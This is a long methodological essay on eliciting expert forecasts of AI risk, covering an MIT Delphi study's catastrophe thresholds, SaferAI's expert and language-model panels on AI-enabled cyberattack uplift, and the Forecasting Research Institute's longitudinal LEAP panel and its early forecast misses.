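The breadth of the catastrophic category probably matters most. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were to use the highest severity level that any of them reached. This instruction appears in MIT FutureTech's interactive *severity likelihood heatmap* but not in the main text. Suppose an expert gives a risk a 1% chance of killing a million people, a 6% chance of causing $100 billion in losses and a 5% chance of ending democracy worldwide. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 11.6%. The risk passes the 10% threshold even though the expert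 thinks mass death is very unlikely.

The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the one for deaths. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year worldwide, and several experts wrote that losses from fraud or cyberattacks involving AI already exceed that. The question is unclear about whether many small losses can be added up or only a single event counts. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that was going well for most people.

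The organisers knew about part of this problem. They had raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the survey on six experts, because current damage already exceeded the lower figure. This left no correct level for someone expecting a $50 billion loss.

Experts also had to decide how much of a loss to attribute to AI. One panellist asked whether to estimate the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. In a comment on Slattery's post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), an organiser's announcement of the study, Vasco Grilo similarly asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered all sources of risk. If they would barely change, the panel may have been rating dangers that are associated with AI but that AI has not made much worse.

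A few very high answers may also have pulled up the means, since Saeri and colleagues note that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which also used five outcomes, the mean for the worst one was 1.8 times the median. If the same ratio held here, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 12%, and the 10% line to about 5.6%.

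MIT's *Delphi findings* adds to the confusion by describing the bars in its severity charts as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". The experts assigned probabilities to the severity levels rather than choosing one, so a bar at 20% means that the panel gave catastrophe a one in five chance on average, not that a fifth of the experts were sure of it.

With five categories, people who are unsure tend to drift towards 20% for each, as in the experiments on default answers. This barely affects the highest estimates, which are already close to 20%, but it could raise the lowest a lot. If the default gets a weight of 0.24, the rough figure from the AI Impacts answers, a reported 21.5% corresponds to a belief of about 22%, a reported 10% to about 6.8%, and a reported 5% to about 0.3%. The finding that all 24 risks keep at least a 5% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations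 is therefore the one most easily explained by the answer scale alone.

It is unclear how letting experts rate only their own fields affects the estimates. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people worry more about the risks they study, which would raise the estimates, but specialists may simply know more. The ranking is also hard to interpret because a different group rated each risk. The one question that everyone answered, on their three greatest concerns, gave a somewhat different order. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question and 20th by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first among the concerns, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked three risks at random.

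Pre-filled answers, by contrast, should not consistently raise or lower estimates. They preserve people's first answers, so if those were too high and the feedback would have corrected them, the final figures stay too high.

The comparison between the two scenarios is also open to bias, because every expert answered both and could guess from the names alone which should get the lower numbers. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. One expert noticed that their own estimates moved by a round 5 or 10 points and wondered how much of that was bias. Experts may also have imagined quite different mitigations, because the organisers deliberately kept the description short. Giving each scenario to a random half of the panel would have kept experts from comparing the two directly, but left fewer answers to each.

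### Against forecasters' estimates

Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". They cite a question on the volunteer forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question's threshold is far lower for deaths and higher for money than the study's. An order of magnitude is also a loose test, since 2.2% would count as consistent with 21.5%.

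The gap with the tournaments is much wider. According to the paper, tournament forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, so the panel's highest estimate is about 60 times the top of that range. The paper attributes the difference to its more lenient definition, which sets the threshold at one million deaths, compared with about 800 million in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The definition also includes financial and political harms, which probably matter even more, since a $100 billion loss need not kill anyone. The study had no question on deaths alone, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap would remain if only deaths counted.

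They also acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Their introduction blurs this difference by attributing a 3% estimate of human extinction from AI to the tournament's forecasters in general, when 3% was the AI experts' median and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

These caveats are in tension with how the paper uses its estimates. It argues that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and MIT's project page says "most established" frameworks would. The two guidelines the paper cites come from US agencies responsible for dams. A footnote warns that the panel's probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A reader can treat the estimates as a good reason to examine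 a risk more closely without accepting that they show it exceeds a regulator's limit.

Some of the answers could in principle be checked in 2030, an advantage over questions about 2100. But the organisers did not specify who would decide whether a loss was due to AI, or which risk had caused it. For example, competitive dynamics could contribute to a disaster without anyone agreeing that they had.

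### Disagreements that more rounds may not settle

Earlier Delphi studies of AI mostly covered its development in particular sectors, such as healthcare and education, and few looked at how to govern it. Organisers who expect conflicting views can use a policy Delphi, which aims to map disagreements instead of reducing them. Saeri and colleagues used a conventional Delphi, but some of their most useful results are about where and why the experts differed.

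They distinguish disputes over vulnerability, which better evidence could in principle settle, from disputes over responsibility, which are largely about values. An example of the second kind is whether a company that rents out computing power should be liable for what its customers' AI systems do. Showing panelists another histogram of each other's opinions gives them no facts relevant to that question, so if their ratings converge, they may only be conforming. For AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend telling decision-makers whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

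On severity, experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their Delphi could not. The evidence so far is discouraging, since eight weeks of adversarial collaboration in 2023 left the two camps almost as far apart as before. Saeri and colleagues also propose a less ambitious step, a separate Delphi study to agree on the severity scale. That would at least show whether experts who give different probabilities have the same catastrophe in mind.

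## Small remote panels on AI-enabled cyber risk

Experts are more likely to have the same event in mind when asked about a small and specific one. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried this with cyberattacks. Its researchers split an attack into steps and asked a few security specialists how much more likely each step would be to succeed as AI models improved. The panels worked remotely and followed the IDEA protocol.

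### How the IDEA protocol works

The name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the version that SaferAI used:

1. Investigate. Each expert reads the background material alone and gives private estimates with written reasons.
2. Discuss. The organisers put the estimates together, pick out the questions that divide the panel most and lead a discussion about them. They summarise the estimates with medians, so one extreme answer has little effect on what the panel sees.
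3. Estimate. Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and gives a second private estimate. Nobody has to agree with the others or change anything.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically and show the result to the experts for comment.

For each quantity, the organisers ask four things in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two. Starting with the extremes should stop experts from settling on a best guess and then adding a little on either side. Letting them choose their own confidence level should also reduce the overconfidence that Baker and colleagues found in students who had to give 90% ranges.

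The drawback is that ranges with different confidence levels are not comparable. The usual remedy is to stretch or shrink every range to one common level. If an expert gives a lowest value $L$, a highest value $U$, a best guess $B$ and a confidence $C$, the range at the common level $S$ runs from

$$B-(B-L)\frac{S}{C} \quad\text{to}\quad B+(U-B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

Suppose two experts both have a best guess of 30%. One gives a range of 20% to 50% with 90% confidence. The other gives 25% to 42% with 50% confidence, which looks more precise. Converting the second range to 90% confidence stretches it around the best guess by a factor of 1.8 (90/50), to 21% to 52%, slightly wider than the first.

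The formula is only a convention. It can push a probability past 100%, so the organiser has to cap it. It also widens ranges too little for many kinds of belief. If the second expert's uncertainty followed a normal curve, going from 50% to 90% confidence would mean widening the range by a factor of about 2.4.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Anca Hanea and colleagues, who helped develop the protocol, used forecasts of geopolitical events to check whether discussion made the experts' errors too similar. They found that the experts lost only a little independence and that the groups' gain in accuracy made up for it.

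In a larger case study from natural resource management, published in 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups. The participants remotely estimated 14 future quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers scored the answers once the outcomes were known. Pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones. The discussion and second round improved both individual and group judgments, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

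All the groups used the same procedure, so the improvement between rounds includes whatever people gained from thinking again. Dalkey's control groups gained nothing from thinking again, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the discussion. Both tests support using the protocol for events that will soon resolve, but SaferAI's questions were about what attackers could do with AI models that did not yet exist.

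### A two-hour pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a pilot on one step of an attack on a large company, creating malicious software. They gave the experts a starting estimate from professional forecasters, a 25% chance that a criminal group would succeed at this step without AI. They then asked what the chance would be if the group could use a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

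The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts worked through five of them in an online workshop, from easiest to hardest. They spent 15 minutes on each puzzle, with seven and a half for reading and making a private estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half for revising the estimate.

The organisers invited 20 specialists and 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two more left after an hour. The organisers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The published table of individual estimates covers seven experts for the two easiest puzzles and five for the rest.

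| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Range before discussion | Range after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 25% to 75% | 25.5% to 30% | 35% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 25% to 55% | 27% to 45% | 36% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 30% to 50% | 30% to 45% | 36% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 32% to 60% | 33% to 60% | 44% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 37% to 75% | 38% to 75% | 57% | 58% |

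Discussion substantially changed the estimates for the first puzzle, mostly because one expert went from 75% to 30%. Nobody else had started above 35%, so that expert had probably misunderstood the question. The range of estimates for the hardest puzzle barely changed.

The organisers had split the experts into two groups, which reached different conclusions. Three people in Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard puzzles. Their final estimates on the last puzzle were 70%, 70% and 75%. The two people in Group B thought that real operations are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Their final estimates were both 38%. No expert's answer came within 11 points of the pooled mean of 58%.

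Groups also diverged in the auditorium experiment in Buenos Aires, but averaging across them cancelled some of the error. If the pilot had used only one group, it would have produced a confident answer of about 72% or 38%, depending on the group. Two groups are enough to reveal the disagreement but too few to show whether it came from the people or from their conversations. The organisers had also put colleagues from the same organisation into different groups, so assignment was not random.

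The private estimates also became less independent of the group as the workshop went on, and only those for the first puzzle were fully independent. One Group B expert, explaining an estimate for the last puzzle before the group discussed it, wrote that earlier discussion had changed what they were looking for.

Experts wanted to know how good the target's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or just once. Some pointed out that a puzzle can take people a long time because it is tedious. Others felt an urge to raise their estimate with every puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that the experts needed a more detailed scenario and more time. Their main result was that models available in early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve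 the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

### Nine experts with 50 estimates each

In December 2025 the same organisation extended the method from one step of an attack to whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attacker and target. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

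A human panel estimated only one of the nine risk models. The organisers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten quantities, and each expert was asked to estimate every quantity at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. Because each estimate used the four-part question, a round required 200 numbers from each expert, plus written reasons. The organisers tried to limit the work by leaving out steps that attackers would complete at least 85% of the time without AI. Even so, one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

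The new design fixed several faults of the pilot. The experts gave both rounds of estimates in their own time, with an online workshop led by superforecasters in between, so they finished all their first-round estimates before any discussion. The organisers offered short calibration exercises and defined a solvable task as one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten.

The experts' answers still differed widely. In a later reanalysis, one measure of the spread fell by about a quarter between the first and second rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. Estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities, and they varied more as the assumed AI became more capable. One expert, who may have overlooked the baseline without AI, gave a figure that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for all five levels.

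Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38 across the nine experts and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. A low correlation can be reasonable, since an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to be confident in an unusual estimate.

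### Turning ranges into a total

The organisers did not stretch the ranges with the formula above. They fitted a curve to each expert's answers, treating the best guess as the most likely value. For quantities they used a distribution whose mean depends on its lowest value $a$, its peak $m$ and its highest value $b$:

$$\mu = \frac{a+4m+b}{6}.$$

If a curve runs from 100 to 1,000 attempts and peaks at 200, its mean is about 317. A panel that averaged only best guesses would miss the effect of the long upper tail.

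A computer then drew thousands of random samples from one expert's curves at a time and multiplied the quantities together. Keeping each expert's answers together matters when the same expert gives high estimates for every quantity. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks costing $10 million each, and another expects 50 attacks costing $50 million each. Their totals are $100 million and $2.5 billion, which average $1.3 billion. Averaging the number of attacks and the cost per attack first would give a total of only $900 million, because that method treats the two quantities as unrelated.

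The researchers list many limitations, including that the nine experts were a convenience sample, that few people know both AI and security well, and that estimates of average damage give little information about rare disasters. They advise against basing decisions directly on the numbers.

The baseline figures also have a weakness, because reviewers saw completed estimates instead of making their own. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, the researchers changed three of 12 estimates, and the reasons given for them, then sent them all to an expert with a warning that some values might be false. He objected to all three. But for one estimate, which they had raised from 50% to 85%, he suggested about 60%. He may have believed 60% all along, or the false number may have pulled his answer up. Asking reviewers for their own figures first would avoid this problem but take more of their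 time.

It may become possible to check some of the answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests comparing them with controlled studies of how much AI helps people at a task, or with security firms' data on attacks. One of the risk models predicts a rise in attacks per attacker that these firms should be able to see, but they may not be able to tell what caused the rise, because AI models and attack rates are changing at the same time.

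### Language models as panellists

Human experts were too scarce for the other eight risk models, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to generate the estimates. They wrote profiles of five imaginary security specialists and prompted the model to answer as each one. They ran only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the results in early trials. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

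The researchers also ran this procedure on the risk model that the human panel had estimated. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and always within 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human panel's, its total would be an eighth as large. In some cases, the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated panel's.

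The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges, which lowers totals even when best guesses agree. A curve from 150 to 250 attempts with its peak at 200 has a mean of 200, compared with 317 for the long-tailed curve. In two of the nine risk models, attackers with the best AI of the time appeared to do less damage than attackers with none. The researchers attribute this partly to simulated experts replacing a lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one.

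Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly. Fritz was also a co-author of the nine-expert study. Their panel is five copies of a language model, each given a different expert profile. Each copy gives a private estimate with reasons, another copy writes an anonymous summary of the numbers and arguments, and the panellists then revise their estimates. Rerunning the nine-expert study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

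To test a panel against known scores, the researchers hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and had the panel estimate it, in a single round, from the other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, the two models' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the other systems' average score. Memory probably does not explain this, because the models did much worse when they had to recall one benchmark's scores without seeing any other scores.

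When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their accuracy, so they had been using knowledge of which systems are stronger. That knowledge is useful, but judging how many criminals will start attacking companies is a different skill. The panellists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Comparisons of model estimates with those of human panels gave mixed results. On the pilot's five puzzles, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 points on average, but the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 could not be close to both. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Group A by 12.8 points. In the nine-expert study, both models tracked the human medians well on probabilities but less well on counts. The table gives the final medians for the most capable level of AI.

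| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the human panel, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. An organiser who ran only one of the models would not have known how much the estimate depended on the choice of model.

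The researchers also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the scientists' median of 120.

Changing the expert profile affects estimates less than changing the model. In the first round, panellists with different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while panellists with the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. Feedback reduced the difference between profiles to 0.5 points, but the difference between models only to 4.4. Five profiles therefore provide much less information than five independent experts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement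 between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

They treat agreement with human experts as supporting evidence, not proof, which seems right. Language models learn from the same reports and papers that experts read, so both can make the same mistake. Nobody has scored the human panels on these questions either. Agreement does show that a simulated panel can often replace a human one in a first draft of a risk model, at least for probabilities near a known baseline. The two kinds of panel differed most on distant or open-ended quantities, where the human experts were also least certain and an organiser most needs help.

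### Language models as facilitators

A language model can also work alongside a human panel. In the Delphi study with 272 experts, a language model drafted the summaries of comments that the experts read between rounds. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro review the literature and answer the same questions as small panels of senior experts. Its answers matched 95% of the conclusions of six published expert consensus statements, mostly on medical topics. Speed and Metwally told the model to use only sources from before each statement, but it may have already learned the conclusions in training, which the instruction could not undo.

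Their main panels, on exercise training, had six senior experts and one round, so they cannot show how a model's summaries affect revisions. A human facilitator chose the sources, wrote the prompts, classified the experts' reasons and settled borderline cases, so the results depend on that person's judgment as well as on the model.

A summary can distort a simulated panel's estimates. The briefing for the nine-expert study said that 30% of ransom victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question didn't make clear which figure panellists should estimate. The human experts started from $550,000, but in both simulated panels, four of the five panellists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. When the researchers reworded the question, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000.

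Under the original wording, one panellist in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel read the question as the human experts had and estimated $575,000 for the lowest level of AI. The summary gave the panel's mean as $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher, but it could not explain the difference because none of the panellists had written down how they read the question. The panellist then cut its estimate to $275,000, citing its position as "an outlier on the high side". In the GPT-5.1 panel, the panellist in the same position kept its estimate. It also noted the likely misunderstanding, but only in the last round, when no other panellist could respond.

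## Repeated surveys of one panel: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track how the same people's forecasts change as AI advances. It sends panelists new questions about once a month, repeats some of the old ones, and plans to continue for at least three years. The exercises described so far could not show such changes, because each finished within weeks or months and AI Impacts drew a new sample every time it repeated its survey.

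### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the study's design and first three surveys, called waves. Each wave is an online questionnaire with five or six forecasting questions, and panellists explain their answers in writing.

| Group | People | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes |
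| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes |
| US public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The institute also gives prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written explanations of them. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers listed about 4,000 people across the four fields, and about 280 of them completed a survey. Other experts joined through routes such as recommendations. About 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those first invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18%. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results, though it cannot correct for traits the organisers did not record.

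Panellists forecast alone. Murphy and colleagues left out team discussion because debate in the 2022 tournament had mostly failed to settle disagreements. After each wave, the institute publishes the results with extracts from the written reasons, so panellists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. Although they first answer a question without seeing the panel's forecasts, their answers to the same question months later may reflect those earlier results.

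Everyone also reads the same background notes, which can push all the answers in one direction. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The notes put the current share at 2%, a figure from an early draft of a paper. The paper's later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The experts' median forecast was 18%. Because everyone saw the same figure, the survey doesn't measure how they would have answered after reading a higher one.

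### Uncertainty and disagreement

On most questions about quantities, panellists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The organisers fit a distribution to each person's answers and average the distributions into a pooled one. Its variance has two sources. If $X$ is the quantity and $i$ is a panellist picked at random,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(X\mid i)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[X\mid i]\big).$$

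The first term is the average uncertainty within each person's forecast, and the second is the disagreement between people's central estimates.

Suppose the three experts on one panel expect a share of 10%, 20% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The three on a second panel expect 18%, 20% and 22%, each with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Both pooled distributions have a standard deviation of just over 9.5 points, but individual uncertainty accounts for 27% of the variance in the first panel and 97% in the second. Discussion might help the first panel, whose members disagree but are each fairly confident, more than the second, whose members give similar estimates and are all unsure.

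Across LEAP's questions, individual experts' own uncertainty explained 49% of the variation, and disagreement between experts explained 51%. Among the public, individual uncertainty explained only 37%.

The estimate that 49% of the total variance lies within individuals takes people's stated ranges at face value, but such ranges are often too narrow. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, students' 90% ranges would have needed to be about two and a half times as wide to contain the right answer 90% of the time. If LEAP's experts were equally overconfident, the variance within individuals would be about six times larger, and its share of the total would rise to about 86%. The panel's resolved questions will eventually show how wide the ranges should have been.

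### Asking the same people again

In the first wave, panellists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels, so each person's rating is a probability-weighted average.

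The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel again nine months later, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Mean rating, summer 2025 | Mean rating, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

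The experts' rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. Dropout cannot have caused the rise, because the same people answered both times, but in the 2022 tournament a median could fall just because worried experts had left.

Delphi rounds are usually only weeks apart, so little else changes and revisions mostly reflect the feedback. LEAP's organisers wait months before asking again, so revisions reflect a mix of AI news, further thought and whatever panellists read in the published results. The organisers cannot separate these influences because no group of panellists went without the results.

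The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 without any debate, whereas months of debate in 2022 had barely narrowed their disagreement about AI risk. The events of those nine months may have changed their views more than arguments had. The superforecasters may also have moved towards the experts' published ratings, as Dalkey's students moved towards the median.

Individual answers changed more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some had presumably changed their minds, but others may just have answered a vague question differently on a different day. Asking a random sample of participants again after two weeks would show how much of the change is noise.

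### A share of votes or a probability

The panel's most disputed question, from its first wave, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

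These are different quantities. Let $r$ be a panellist's probability that progress really will be rapid, $h$ the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and $l$ the share they expect to choose it if it isn't. The share they should expect overall is

$$s = r\,h + (1-r)\,l, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{s-l}{h-l}.$$

An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI:

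| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 15% | 11% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The two numbers match only in special cases, such as the first row, where the panel always judges correctly and unanimously.

Panellists could also misread the question in several ways. For someone with the beliefs in the second row, the average expected share is 23%, which is the best answer under the squared-error rule that the organisers use for such questions. The single most likely share is 15%, and the chance that "rapid" gets the most votes is 11%. One panellist admitted online to having confused the share of the panel with the chance of "rapid" getting the most votes. If others did the same, the published average combines answers to different questions.

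*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow, 2025) raised the problem on a discussion forum, where others also discussed it. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

The question asks forecasters to predict a panel vote because people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct probability hard to score. The organisers can count the votes and reward accurate forecasts. This is a form of metaprediction, like the reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament. The drawback is that each answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Organisers who want both measures can also ask for the direct probability, without scoring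 it.

Yarrow originally objected to the slowest scenario, in which AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. Panellists could not choose anything slower, and Yarrow worried that such an ambitious minimum would pull their answers upwards.

A co-author replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so anyone expecting less progress would pick "slow". The co-author added that more scenarios would have lengthened the survey and that other questions allowed very low answers. Some panellists had objected that the slow scenario had already come true. Another commenter pointed out that the experts' average for "slow" was only 28%, which suggests that few experts found it too ambitious.

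Yarrow answered that a high figure for "slow" could equally be taken as proof that people had not been swayed by the wording. If any result can count as reassurance, the result is no evidence about the wording. This seems right, whatever one thinks of the scenario itself. By late 2026 AI models were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious. The scenario's effect on the answers is still unknown, and only a randomised comparison with a slower minimum could measure it.

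One hint that the format affected the answers is that the public gave "rapid" a higher share than the experts did, 26%, despite expecting less progress on most questions. The public was probably less sure than the experts, and unsure people tend towards equal shares, which would be 33% for each of the three options.

Murphy and colleagues wrote that they had already tested different default values in the answer forms and different option orders, and planned to test question wording and order. The author who replied to Yarrow also promised results on framing. The institute's summaries of the fourth, eighth and ninth waves do not include any such results.

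### The year most panellists will agree

The eighth wave used a better form of metaprediction, asking for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The organisers can score this as an ordinary yes/no question. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

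The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Panellists then estimated when it would happen, assuming that it would. The experts' median estimates were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance of no agreement this century, so it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These results are approximate because medians across people do not multiply exactly.

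The date also refers to a vote, which could come some time after the technology. The panel would also have to keep running until then, which would be hard to ensure when only three years of surveys have been promised.

### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe if progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of about a tenth of humanity or more within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

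| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A single unconditional number can hide why forecasters disagree, or that they disagree at all. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. Another gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, but puts the risk at 34% if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. Both would answer 5.2% if asked only for the probability of catastrophe. If progress turned out to be rapid, the first would say 10% and the second 34%.

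Experts seem to disagree in this way about the economy. In a related study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced experts' disagreement mainly to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and much less to beliefs about how fast it would arrive.

Calculating an overall risk from conditional answers still requires a probability for each scenario, and the 23% from the first wave isn't enough to determine those probabilities. That answer is compatible with either a 6% or a 33% chance of rapid progress. If every future that isn't rapid is treated as slow, the overall risk by 2100 would be about 2.5% with a 6% chance of rapid progress and about 4.6% with a 33% chance.

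Panellists who imagine rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation or fiercer competition, so the fivefold difference between the scenarios does not show that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. The names "slow" and "rapid" also make it obvious which scenario should get the higher estimate, as with the two mitigation scenarios in the 272-expert Delphi study. The organisers will be able to score only the forecasts for a scenario that comes true.

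In the same wave, the institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The same panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% or less. This gap fits the view that the Delphi study's 21.5% is high in large part because of its $100 billion threshold.

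### The first misses

The panel is young, but events have already overtaken some of its forecasts.

| Question | When asked | Experts' median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
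| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

The experts gave the event a 60% chance and it happened, so that forecast is not a miss. The shorter-run forecasts did worse. If all three dates resolve as "yes", the median expert's Brier scores are 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040, on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better.

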